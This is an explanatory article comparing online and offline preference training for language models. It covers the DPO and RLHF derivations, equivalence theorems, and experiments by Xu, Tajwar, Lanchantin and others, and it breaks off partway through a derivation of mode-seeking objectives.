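# Why on-policy methods beat offline preference training: three 2024 studies and later tests of them

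## Online and offline preference training, and why a gap between them was unexpected

Preference training is a late stage of language model development in which developers use comparisons between responses to steer the model towards answers people prefer. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good example answers. In offline training, developers collect a fixed set of compared responses beforehand and train the model on it. In online training, the model writes new responses during training, a second model scores them, and developers use the scores to update the first model. Three studies from April and May 2024 found that online training gave better models. This was unexpected because, in theory, the two methods should produce the same result.

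Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it π. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The reference policy, π₀, is the model that training starts from, normally the SFT model.

### From comparisons to a reward

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a judge preferred and a response y⁻ that the judge rejected. To turn such choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in rewards:

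P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Nobody observes the true reward, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over the pairs.

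The policy then has to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began. The standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average E runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

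The usual algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses from the policy, scores them, subtracts the penalty, and raises the probability of responses that did better than expected, while limiting the size of each step.

### How DPO follows from the same objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact: the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

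π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, take the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the formula useless for direct computation. But it can be turned around to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

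The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ).

This is an ordinary classification loss. Each update pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The push is stronger for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

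### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives both responses to a prompt a probability of 0.2. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training raises the probability of the preferred response to 0.3 and lowers that of the rejected one to 0.1, the margin inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 1.5 − log 0.5), about 0.110, and the loss falls to about 0.640.

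Now suppose training moves them to 0.15 and 0.05 instead. The preferred response is again three times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is again 0.640. But the preferred response is now less likely than before training, and 0.2 of probability has gone to responses nobody compared. The loss would be the same whether those were paraphrases of the preferred response or gibberish.

The KL penalty in the original objective does differ between the two outcomes. The first policy has a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.05 if the probabilities of all other responses stay the same. The second has a divergence of at least 0.12, and about 0.95 if the whole 0.2 goes to one response that had a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy. Calculating this requires information about responses outside the pair, which online training gets by sampling them.

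This also happens in real models. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where preferred responses lose probability even as the loss falls. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers and found that teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In a larger experiment, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The decline in probability also tends to continue. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

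However, a fall in the probability of the preferred responses does not always mean the model is getting worse. If SFT has already trained the reference policy on those responses, almost any movement away from that policy will make them less likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that quality at first improved as these probabilities fell, and got worse only past a certain point.

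### Over-optimization

That turning point is an instance of over-optimization, where further gains on the learned objective lower true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of them. As a policy optimized against a small model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants.

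Two side results from Gao and colleagues matter for any comparison of training methods. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. They also found that different methods increase KL divergence at very different rates, so they advise against using it to compare how much two algorithms have optimized.

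DPO over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. For a while, it was unclear whether it would. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three offline losses and seven values of β. As KL divergence increased, quality rose and then fell in the same hump shape, and runs with a loose constraint often peaked after only a quarter of the data.

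### Loss, responses and labels

Arguments about "DPO against PPO" often run together three choices that developers can make separately.

One is the loss, for which PPO and DPO are two options and IPO (identity preference optimization) is a third. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) defines the IPO loss as the squared distance between the DPO-style difference of log-ratios (without the factor β) and a fixed target, 1/(2τ). The DPO loss keeps falling as this difference grows, whereas the IPO loss rises once the difference passes the target. Like DPO, IPO depends only on the two responses in the pair, so it cannot distinguish the two outcomes in the worked example.

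Preference training methods also differ in where the responses come from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a number, s, which is how many training steps pass before the model that generates responses is updated to match the current policy. When s = 1, the current policy generates every response and training is online. If the generating model is never updated, s is infinite and training is offline. Training with values in between (the paper tests 5, 10 and 100) is semi-online, as is the older practice of running DPO in a few large rounds. The paper uses the same DPO loss across the whole range, so DPO does not require a fixed dataset.

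Responses are on-policy when the current policy generated them, and they become more off-policy as the policy moves away from the model that generated them. In the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues describe a recipe in which the reference policy generates the response pairs, so the pairs start on-policy and become off-policy during training. In practice, they reused public datasets. The summarization pairs came from a different SFT model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity they did not know.

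The remaining choice is the source of the labels, which can be people, a reward model or, for mathematics, a program that checks the answer. Online training normally relies on a reward model because people are too slow to judge every new sample, but people can still label samples between rounds. For ChatGPT, OpenAI reports that trainers ranked sampled responses, that it used the rankings to train a reward model and then fine-tuned with PPO, and that it repeated this process several times.

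| Set-up | Loss | Who writes the responses | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | DPO | Other models, before training | People or a stronger model |
| Standard RLHF | PPO | The current policy | A reward model fitted to human comparisons |
| Semi-online DPO | DPO | A copy of the policy, refreshed at intervals | A reward model or an answer checker |
| Online DPO | DPO | The current policy | A reward model or an answer checker |

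The first and second rows differ in all three ways, so a difference in results could come from any of them.

### Opinion in early 2024

The 2023 DPO paper reported better results for DPO than for PPO in summarizing Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO is notoriously hard to tune.

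DPO took some months to catch on. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that most openly released "aligned" models in May 2023 had been through SFT only, and that people needed until the autumn to find data and settings with which DPO worked. Two openly released families of DPO models, Zephyr and Tülu 2, followed, one of which reached 70 billion parameters. That December, in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, credited their success more to data and hyperparameters than to the loss. Some evidence favoured online methods, however. The makers of Starling, another open model, had seen no significant improvement from DPO in a preliminary test and chose an online method, and a comparison by Nvidia slightly favoured PPO. Lambert considered none of this conclusive.

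In the spring, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) opened by noting that the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, used PPO, while DPO led many academic benchmarks. PPO may have been better when experts used it, but the difference could equally have arisen because the big laboratories had better data, including fresh human labels in every round.

### Why theory predicted no gap

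Suppose offline DPO and online training use the same human comparisons. Offline DPO fits a policy to them directly. Online training fits a reward model to them with the same kind of loss, then uses that model to score new responses from the policy. No person sees these responses, and their labels are extrapolated from the original comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies the data-processing inequality here, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. Fitting a reward model can therefore only lose information about what people prefer, and sampling from the policy cannot restore it. In principle, sampling is unnecessary, since someone with the reward model and unlimited computing power could calculate the best policy directly.

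They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes give the same policy. Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping probability spread out. It assumes that each procedure finds the true optimum of its objective, and that reward models and policies have matching expressive power, meaning that the reward functions the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities that the available policies give to responses.

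Under these assumptions, fitting the reward model and fitting the policy offline are the same problem, because both minimize the same loss over the same set of functions. The best reward model is therefore the log-probability under the best offline policy. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that maximizes this reward plus entropy, which is the same offline policy.

The second theorem restores the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO agree. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the network can represent both the policy that minimizes the DPO loss among all possible policies and the policy that minimizes the same loss without a reference policy. Neither theorem depends on the number of comparisons or how well they cover the possible responses.

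For simplicity, the proofs treat each optimum as unique, but Swamy and colleagues note that the argument otherwise applies to sets of optima. This qualification matters in the worked example, where very different policies had the same loss. Reward models trained on that one pair could also differ widely, since a single comparison does not determine the score of any third response. In such cases, the theorems show that two sets of solutions are the same, but they do not determine which solution a real training run reaches.

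More recent theory also suggests that the number of comparisons limits the gain from preference training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K is large enough, only more comparisons raise this ceiling, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by only about 12%. The bound holds for any method of using the comparisons, online or offline. However, the proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models are useful largely because they generalize to such responses.

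Online training still performed better in the three 2024 studies and in Swamy and colleagues' own controlled experiments. At least one of the theorems' assumptions must therefore fail in practice.

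## Xu et al. on PPO against DPO and the responses that the data leave out

The equivalence theorems do not show which assumption fails in practice. In April 2024, Xu and colleagues attributed the failure to responses that appear in none of the comparisons. They argue that DPO can move probability to these responses without increasing its loss, as in the worked example, whereas PPO would sample and score them. They support this with a theorem, a toy experiment and tests on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, because its proof depends on a condition that language models do not meet.

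### The theorem and its counterexample

In Theorem 4.1, the PPO set contains every policy that results from fitting a reward model to the data as well as possible and then optimizing the RLHF objective exactly. The DPO set contains every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. According to the theorem, the DPO set contains the whole PPO set and other policies as well.

The first part follows from the derivation of DPO. If a policy is optimal for some reward model, its DPO loss equals that model's loss on the data, so a policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model minimizes the DPO loss. If such a model wrongly gives high scores to rambling answers and PPO exploits the error, the resulting policy is also one of DPO's solutions. DPO can therefore learn the same mistakes without using a separate reward model.

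Xu and colleagues give an example to show that DPO has further solutions. The example has three responses and one comparison, in which the judge preferred y₁ to y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO policy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), because the two reference probabilities cancel. The loss is zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive. Such a policy can put 0.9 on y₃, which nobody judged, and have the same loss as one that always gives the preferred answer, y₁. PPO's optimal policy gives y₃ zero probability, because it multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, and the reference probability of y₃ is zero.

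### Without the zero, the difference disappears

Language models compute probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token, and so every response, a probability above zero. Xu and colleagues do not work through this case, so the argument that follows is a deduction from the formulas above.

Let π be a policy that minimizes the DPO loss, and suppose that π and the reference policy π₀ both give every response some probability. Define a reward from the policy:

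r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

The loss of this reward on the comparisons is exactly the DPO loss of π, so no reward model fits the data better. The optimal policy for r is π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z. This simplifies to π/Z, and Z = 1 because the probabilities in π already sum to one. So π is also what PPO would reach, if it optimized perfectly, with a reward model that fits the data as well as any other. Every DPO solution is then a PPO solution, and the two sets coincide. (In the three-response example the loss only approaches zero as b shrinks, but the policy and its reward have equal losses all the way down.)

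For instance, suppose the reference probabilities were changed to 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, with β = 0.1. If the reward model scored y₃ about 0.54 above y₁, and y₂ far below both, PPO would give y₃ a probability of 0.9. The data cannot rule out those scores because no comparison includes y₃.

The equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since it holds however poorly the data cover the possible responses. But the danger that Xu and colleagues describe is real. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that even when the reference policy gives every response some probability, DPO's solutions include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses outside the data. Their proof assumes that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each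 response. Under those conditions, raising β slows the drift toward such policies but does not change where it can end. The deduction also shows that a reward model with a separate parameter for each response faces the same danger.

### What survives in practice

Even when PPO and DPO have the same set of solutions, they can produce different policies, because in practice reward models generalize beyond the compared responses and training stops long before it reaches any limit. In a toy experiment by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but PPO kept their probability low and found the best policy. This result does not depend on a reference probability of zero. In language models, *Rethinking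 DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two responses in each pair and found that it fell steadily during DPO training, so probability shifted to other responses.

The KL penalty may also matter, since only PPO applies it to sampled responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO has a performance guarantee only under global coverage, which means that no policy can give a response more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. The guarantee weakens as that multiple grows. Online RLHF needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because the penalty on sampled responses keeps the trained policy within that range when rewards are bounded.

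Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding to ordinary DPO a KL penalty computed on freshly sampled, unlabeled responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, still below PPO's.

An appendix to Xu et al. suggests that the penalty is not the main reason for PPO's lead, at least in dialogue. With no penalty (β = 0), PPO scored 0.705 on a separate reward model, compared with 0.718 at the default setting. DPO's best score was 0.611. The penalty mattered more on programming problems, where PPO solved 13.0% without it and 15.1% with it, and DPO solved at most 12.6%.

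Later theoretical work has identified other conditions under which the methods might differ. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, consider a reference policy that strongly favors the worse response. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of one point, RLHF multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference policy favors the worse response by more than that, the optimal RLHF policy still gives it the higher probability. Such ratios are possible for long responses, whose probabilities are products over hundreds of tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimize different objectives, which seems too strong. The formula that links rewards to log-ratios still holds in this case, so with enough comparisons both methods have the same optimum, even though it is not a good one.

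A gap more plausibly comes from limits on what the networks can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF can do better than DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the best policy. In some of these cases, even online DPO still does worse. DPO can do better when the reward model is the more limited of the two.

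### Tests on safety data

The first large experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people labeled pairs of responses for both helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues counted the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and scored the results with the dataset's official evaluation models, which they had not used in training. A helpfulness score of zero matches the model that SafeRLHF's creators released.

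| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after the same extra SFT | 99.6% | +4.47 |

The extra SFT brought the reference policy closer to the preference data, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16 points. PPO was nearly as safe without it. In iterative DPO, a form of semi-online training, a reward model labeled new responses in each round. The safety rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. This is good evidence that stale responses caused much of DPO's low safety rate, although the labels also changed. Stale responses do not explain the low helpfulness, which stayed around −3 in every round.

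DPO's result also depended heavily on which pairs it was trained on. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised its safety rate to 80.8% and its helpfulness to +2.46. When the researchers also removed pairs in which both were safe, safety rose to 95.8% but helpfulness fell to −2.86. Removing both kinds of pair also lowered PPO's helpfulness, to −8.04, and its model often refused to answer.

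### Tuning PPO

Xu and colleagues also had to tune PPO to obtain its lead, and they identified three settings that mattered. Advantage normalization rescales the estimates of how much better or worse each response did than expected, so updates have a similar size from batch to batch. Large batches make those updates less noisy. The third setting replaces the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy's parameters, so the reference slowly follows the policy.

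The effect was largest on APPS, a set of programming problems in three levels of difficulty. On the introductory problems, CodeLlama-34B solved 38.6% within five attempts after SFT. PPO with a batch size of 64 and none of the three settings cut this to 18.0%. Advantage normalization brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference to 44.4%. Someone who tried PPO on code without these settings would reasonably have concluded that it did not work. In dialogue, PPO scored 0.706 without the settings, and all three together added only 0.012.

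The moving reference also complicates the theory, because it improved the results even though it lets the policy move further from the SFT model. A strict penalty for leaving the original reference policy is therefore unlikely to explain PPO's strength on these tasks.

### Dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues measured a reward score of 0.718 for PPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.611 for offline DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons of assistant responses. Direct comparisons were less decisive. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to offline DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. It preferred PPO's to iterative DPO's by 36 to 28. These differences could be due to chance, although human raters also favored PPO over offline DPO, by 45 to 29.

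The gap was much wider on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten after the programs were run on the public test cases. CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO, ahead of the 16.4% of AlphaCode, a larger specialist system from 2022. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%. Offline DPO solved none and produced many meaningless snippets of code.

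These are the paper's most striking numbers, but they are hard to interpret. PPO and DPO differed in their loss as well as their data. PPO trained on its own programs for up to 16 passes through the problems, and its reward was the result of running each program on the tests. DPO trained for one pass on correct and incorrect solutions supplied with the dataset. Because PPO used no learned reward model, the comparison is little evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the reward can be wrong. Xu and colleagues also put more effort into tuning PPO, while for DPO they mainly varied the batch size.

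Iterative DPO on APPS was not fully on-policy either. The researchers sampled five programs per problem, and if none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. So on the hardest problems, the training pairs matched the model's incorrect programs with code it had not written. Iterative DPO did worse than SFT at all three model sizes.

On the introductory APPS problems, PPO scored slightly lower than SFT at 7 billion parameters (29.4% against 30.0%), but higher at 13 billion (36.4% against 33.7%) and 34 billion (44.4% against 38.6%).

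### Separating the loss from the sampling

In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues used the same DPO loss for offline, semi-online and online training, which helps to show whether the loss or the sampling was responsible. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also generated the offline responses. For comparison, they ran GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an online relative of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each by how much it beats the group's average.

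They trained one set of models on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers, and another on real user requests, using a reward model to score the responses. Math500 tests competition mathematics. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's response over a baseline model's, with a correction for length.

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o |
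|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2–58.9 | 78.7–81.6 | 58.5–61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

(The headings in the paper's main results table swap two columns between AlpacaEval and another benchmark. The figures here follow the order that a later table in the paper confirms.)

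With the same loss, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and by 23 to 30 points on AlpacaEval. Changing the loss from online DPO to GRPO made far less difference. The responses also did not have to come from the very latest version of the model. On mathematics, updating the generator only every 100 steps gave the highest score, though the semi-online and online results are too close to rank.

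This makes it unlikely that the DPO loss alone explains the failures on code that Xu and colleagues observed. The way they built their preference pairs may have contributed. When all the sampled answers to a problem were wrong, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the problem instead of bringing in a solution from outside. However, nobody has run both recipes on the same programming tasks.

The experiment has its own weaknesses. On mathematics, the researchers refreshed the reference model in semi-online and online DPO but not in offline DPO, so sampling was not the only difference. The instruction-following runs avoid this problem because the reference stayed fixed in all the DPO runs. However, their reward model favored long answers, and responses grew longer during online training, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit the effect. Online training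 on user requests also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, so a higher AlpacaEval score did not mean the model was better at everything. All the results come from one base model.

### Rankings change with model size

A different base model or model size could change how the methods rank. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (March 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same code and data pipeline. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and adjusts for length, scored lowest of the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, but highest of all the methods tested at 7 billion, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO.

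The ranking of online training against DPO also changed with model size. At 0.5 billion parameters, Li's version of GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. At 1.5 billion, it scored 58.0% and DPO scored 49.1%. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems by itself to learn from its own successes. That explanation would also fit the APPS results, where PPO's advantage over SFT grew with model size.

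Li did not run online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether their lead lasts at those sizes. The 7-billion-parameter models were also trained by updating only a small set of added weights, though a check at 3 billion found little difference from full training. Some of the change in ranking came from formatting, because the scoring required answers in a particular form and SimPO's larger model was especially good at producing it. On MATH, a harder test, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO and DPO scored 26.6% and 26.5%.

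## Tajwar et al. on when on-policy sampling and negative gradients help

Xu and colleagues' experiments could not show which differences between PPO and DPO gave PPO its lead. Later the same month, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested the algorithms' ingredients separately. They concluded that sampling responses from the current policy helps, as does explicitly lowering the probability of bad responses. Both mattered most when the reference policy rarely gave good responses. The experiments support this for small models and simple rewards. The theory fits less well, because it predicts the least benefit for the rarest responses.

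### How the study sorts methods

Besides whether a method samples on-policy, Tajwar et al. consider whether it makes more than one update on each sample (sample reuse) and whether its updates explicitly lower the probability of some responses (a negative gradient).

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, samples a batch of responses and subtracts the batch's average reward from each response's reward. The update makes above-average responses more likely and uses a negative gradient to make the rest less likely. REINFORCE then discards the samples. PPO works similarly but can make several updates on the same samples, and it stops using a sample once its probability has changed too much.

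Other methods only train the model to imitate responses. Best-of-N takes N responses to a prompt and trains the model on the one with the highest reward. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains on all the responses but gives more weight to higher-reward ones. Pref-FT fine-tunes on the preferred response in each pair and ignores the rejected one.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
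|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online best-of-N, online RWR | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO, IPO | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Offline best-of-N, offline RWR, Pref-FT | No | Does not apply | No |

Tajwar and colleagues expected the value of on-policy sampling and of negative gradients to depend on two conditions. One is whether high-reward responses are already likely under the reference policy, which determines how far the policy has to move. The other is whether the preference data overlap with the reference policy's responses. If they do not, a reward model fitted to those data may score the policy's own samples inaccurately.

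### Fresh samples help most when good responses are rare

The simplest test was a bandit problem, in which a learner makes one choice and receives one reward. The prompt was a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and the response was a sequence of 10 tokens. Each token had its own reward, and the reward for the response was their average. The reference policy favored tokens around number 15. One reward function, R₁, peaked far away at token 70, and the other, R₂, peaked nearby at token 20. The learner was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters. It received the true reward, so errors in a reward model could not affect the results.

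With a fixed total number of samples, online best-of-N learned faster and reached higher reward when it drew the samples in small, frequent batches. Large batches, which become outdated as the policy changes, did much more harm under R₁ than under R₂.

The tokens that R₁ rewards are only moderately rare, though. From the formula for the reference policy, about one token in twenty falls within ten places of token 70, so roughly three in ten or more sampled responses contain a good token. Those responses score higher than the others, so the policy can improve one token at a time.

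The next three tests used language models and rewards based on length. Min Length rewarded short responses, which the reference policy rarely produced. Mode Length rewarded responses close to the dataset's average length of 203, which were already common. Skew Length used the same reward as Min Length, but the researchers truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data to short random lengths, so the data overlapped little with the reference policy. In all three, the researchers trained the policy against a reward model fitted to preference pairs and tracked the true reward.

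They controlled how stale the responses were by changing the batch size while keeping each update at 64 responses. With a batch of 64, the current policy had just written all of them. With a batch of 256, PPO made four updates before sampling again, so the last update used responses from a policy three updates old.

In Min Length, smaller batches led PPO to shorter responses in fewer updates. In Skew Length, the gaps in the reward model's score were much larger. Batch size hardly mattered in Mode Length, though some runs with the freshest samples were unstable. REINFORCE and RWR showed broadly the same pattern.

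These results seem to conflict with those of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose DPO runs tolerated samples up to 100 steps old. This may be because their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already gave good responses fairly often, as in Mode Length. But the two studies also used different losses and tasks, so this is only a guess.

Tajwar et al. also ran a more realistic test on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback on responses to instructions. Pythia-1.4B generated two responses to each prompt, and a gold reward model chose the better one. Fresher samples again led to a higher gold reward with both REINFORCE and RWR. This was the paper's only test of freshness on realistic preferences, and the model was small even for 2024.

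Reusing samples was less harmful than letting them go stale. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Best-of-N improved when the number of updates rose from one to two but got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its rule of ignoring samples whose probability has changed too much. That cannot be the full explanation, because PPO follows the same rule when it works through a large batch, yet stale samples still slowed it down.

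### Offline methods with and without a negative gradient

To isolate the effect of the negative gradient, the researchers compared methods that learned from fixed data. In the bandit problem, IPO found better policies than best-of-N and RWR, especially under R₁. They then added a term to best-of-N that lowered the probability of the responses it had not chosen. This brought best-of-N's performance close to IPO's, which is good evidence that the negative gradient caused much of the difference. The term was unstable, so they had to switch it off for responses whose probability was already low. In a simpler version of the bandit problem with one-token responses, plain best-of-N beat IPO under R₂.

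DPO beat Pref-FT and offline RWR in Min Length and Skew Length, and the three methods performed about equally in Mode Length. DPO also improved the gold reward more than Pref-FT did on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset with responses from several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The UltraFeedback runs started from Mistral-7B, the largest model in the study. These runs included only offline methods, so they are evidence that the negative gradient helps but don't test on-policy sampling.

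The negative gradient did not always make preferred responses more likely. In the bandit problem, IPO raised their probability when there were few prompts and lowered it when there were many. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the probability of both responses in a pair. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, it raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the DPO results differed because the larger model had more capacity and because UltraFeedback's pairs, written by different models, were easier to tell apart. Model and dataset changed together, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

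Pref-FT made both responses more likely, even though it trained only on the preferred one, and the gap between their probabilities stayed close to zero. DPO widened the gap in every case. When the preferred response also became less likely, the lost probability went to responses outside the pair.

### Combining the two

Online DPO, which Tajwar et al. call on-policy DPO, uses both on-policy sampling and negative gradients. They ran it in the length tasks and used IPO in the same way in the bandit problem.

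| Method | Bandit reward, R₁ | Length in Min Length | Length in Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| Online RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

On-policy DPO beat PPO in both length tasks, where shorter is better. It beat offline DPO on length only in Skew Length. In Min Length the two reached the same result, but on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours and offline DPO took 1.3.

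Offline DPO also beat PPO in Min Length and did no worse in Skew Length, where the results vary too much to rank the two. So on-policy sampling did not always beat offline training, and the choice of loss mattered at least as much. The tasks are also artificial, since a perfect score in Skew Length means an empty response. Tajwar and colleagues did not run on-policy DPO on AlpacaFarm or UltraFeedback, and they caution that on-policy DPO will not always beat PPO.

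### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

The paper explains both ingredients by the direction in which a method measures its distance from the optimal policy. Let q be the optimal policy and p the current one. The KL divergence between them depends on which comes first:

Forward: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p)

Reverse: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The forward version is large if p gives little probability to any response that q favors, so minimizing it spreads probability over all of them, which is called mode-covering. The reverse version penalizes p only where p puts probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a model can then concentrate on one group of good responses and ignore the others, which is called mode-seeking.

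Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse version. This follows from the formula that DPO uses to write the reward in terms of the best policy, π*. Substituting it into the RLHF objective gives

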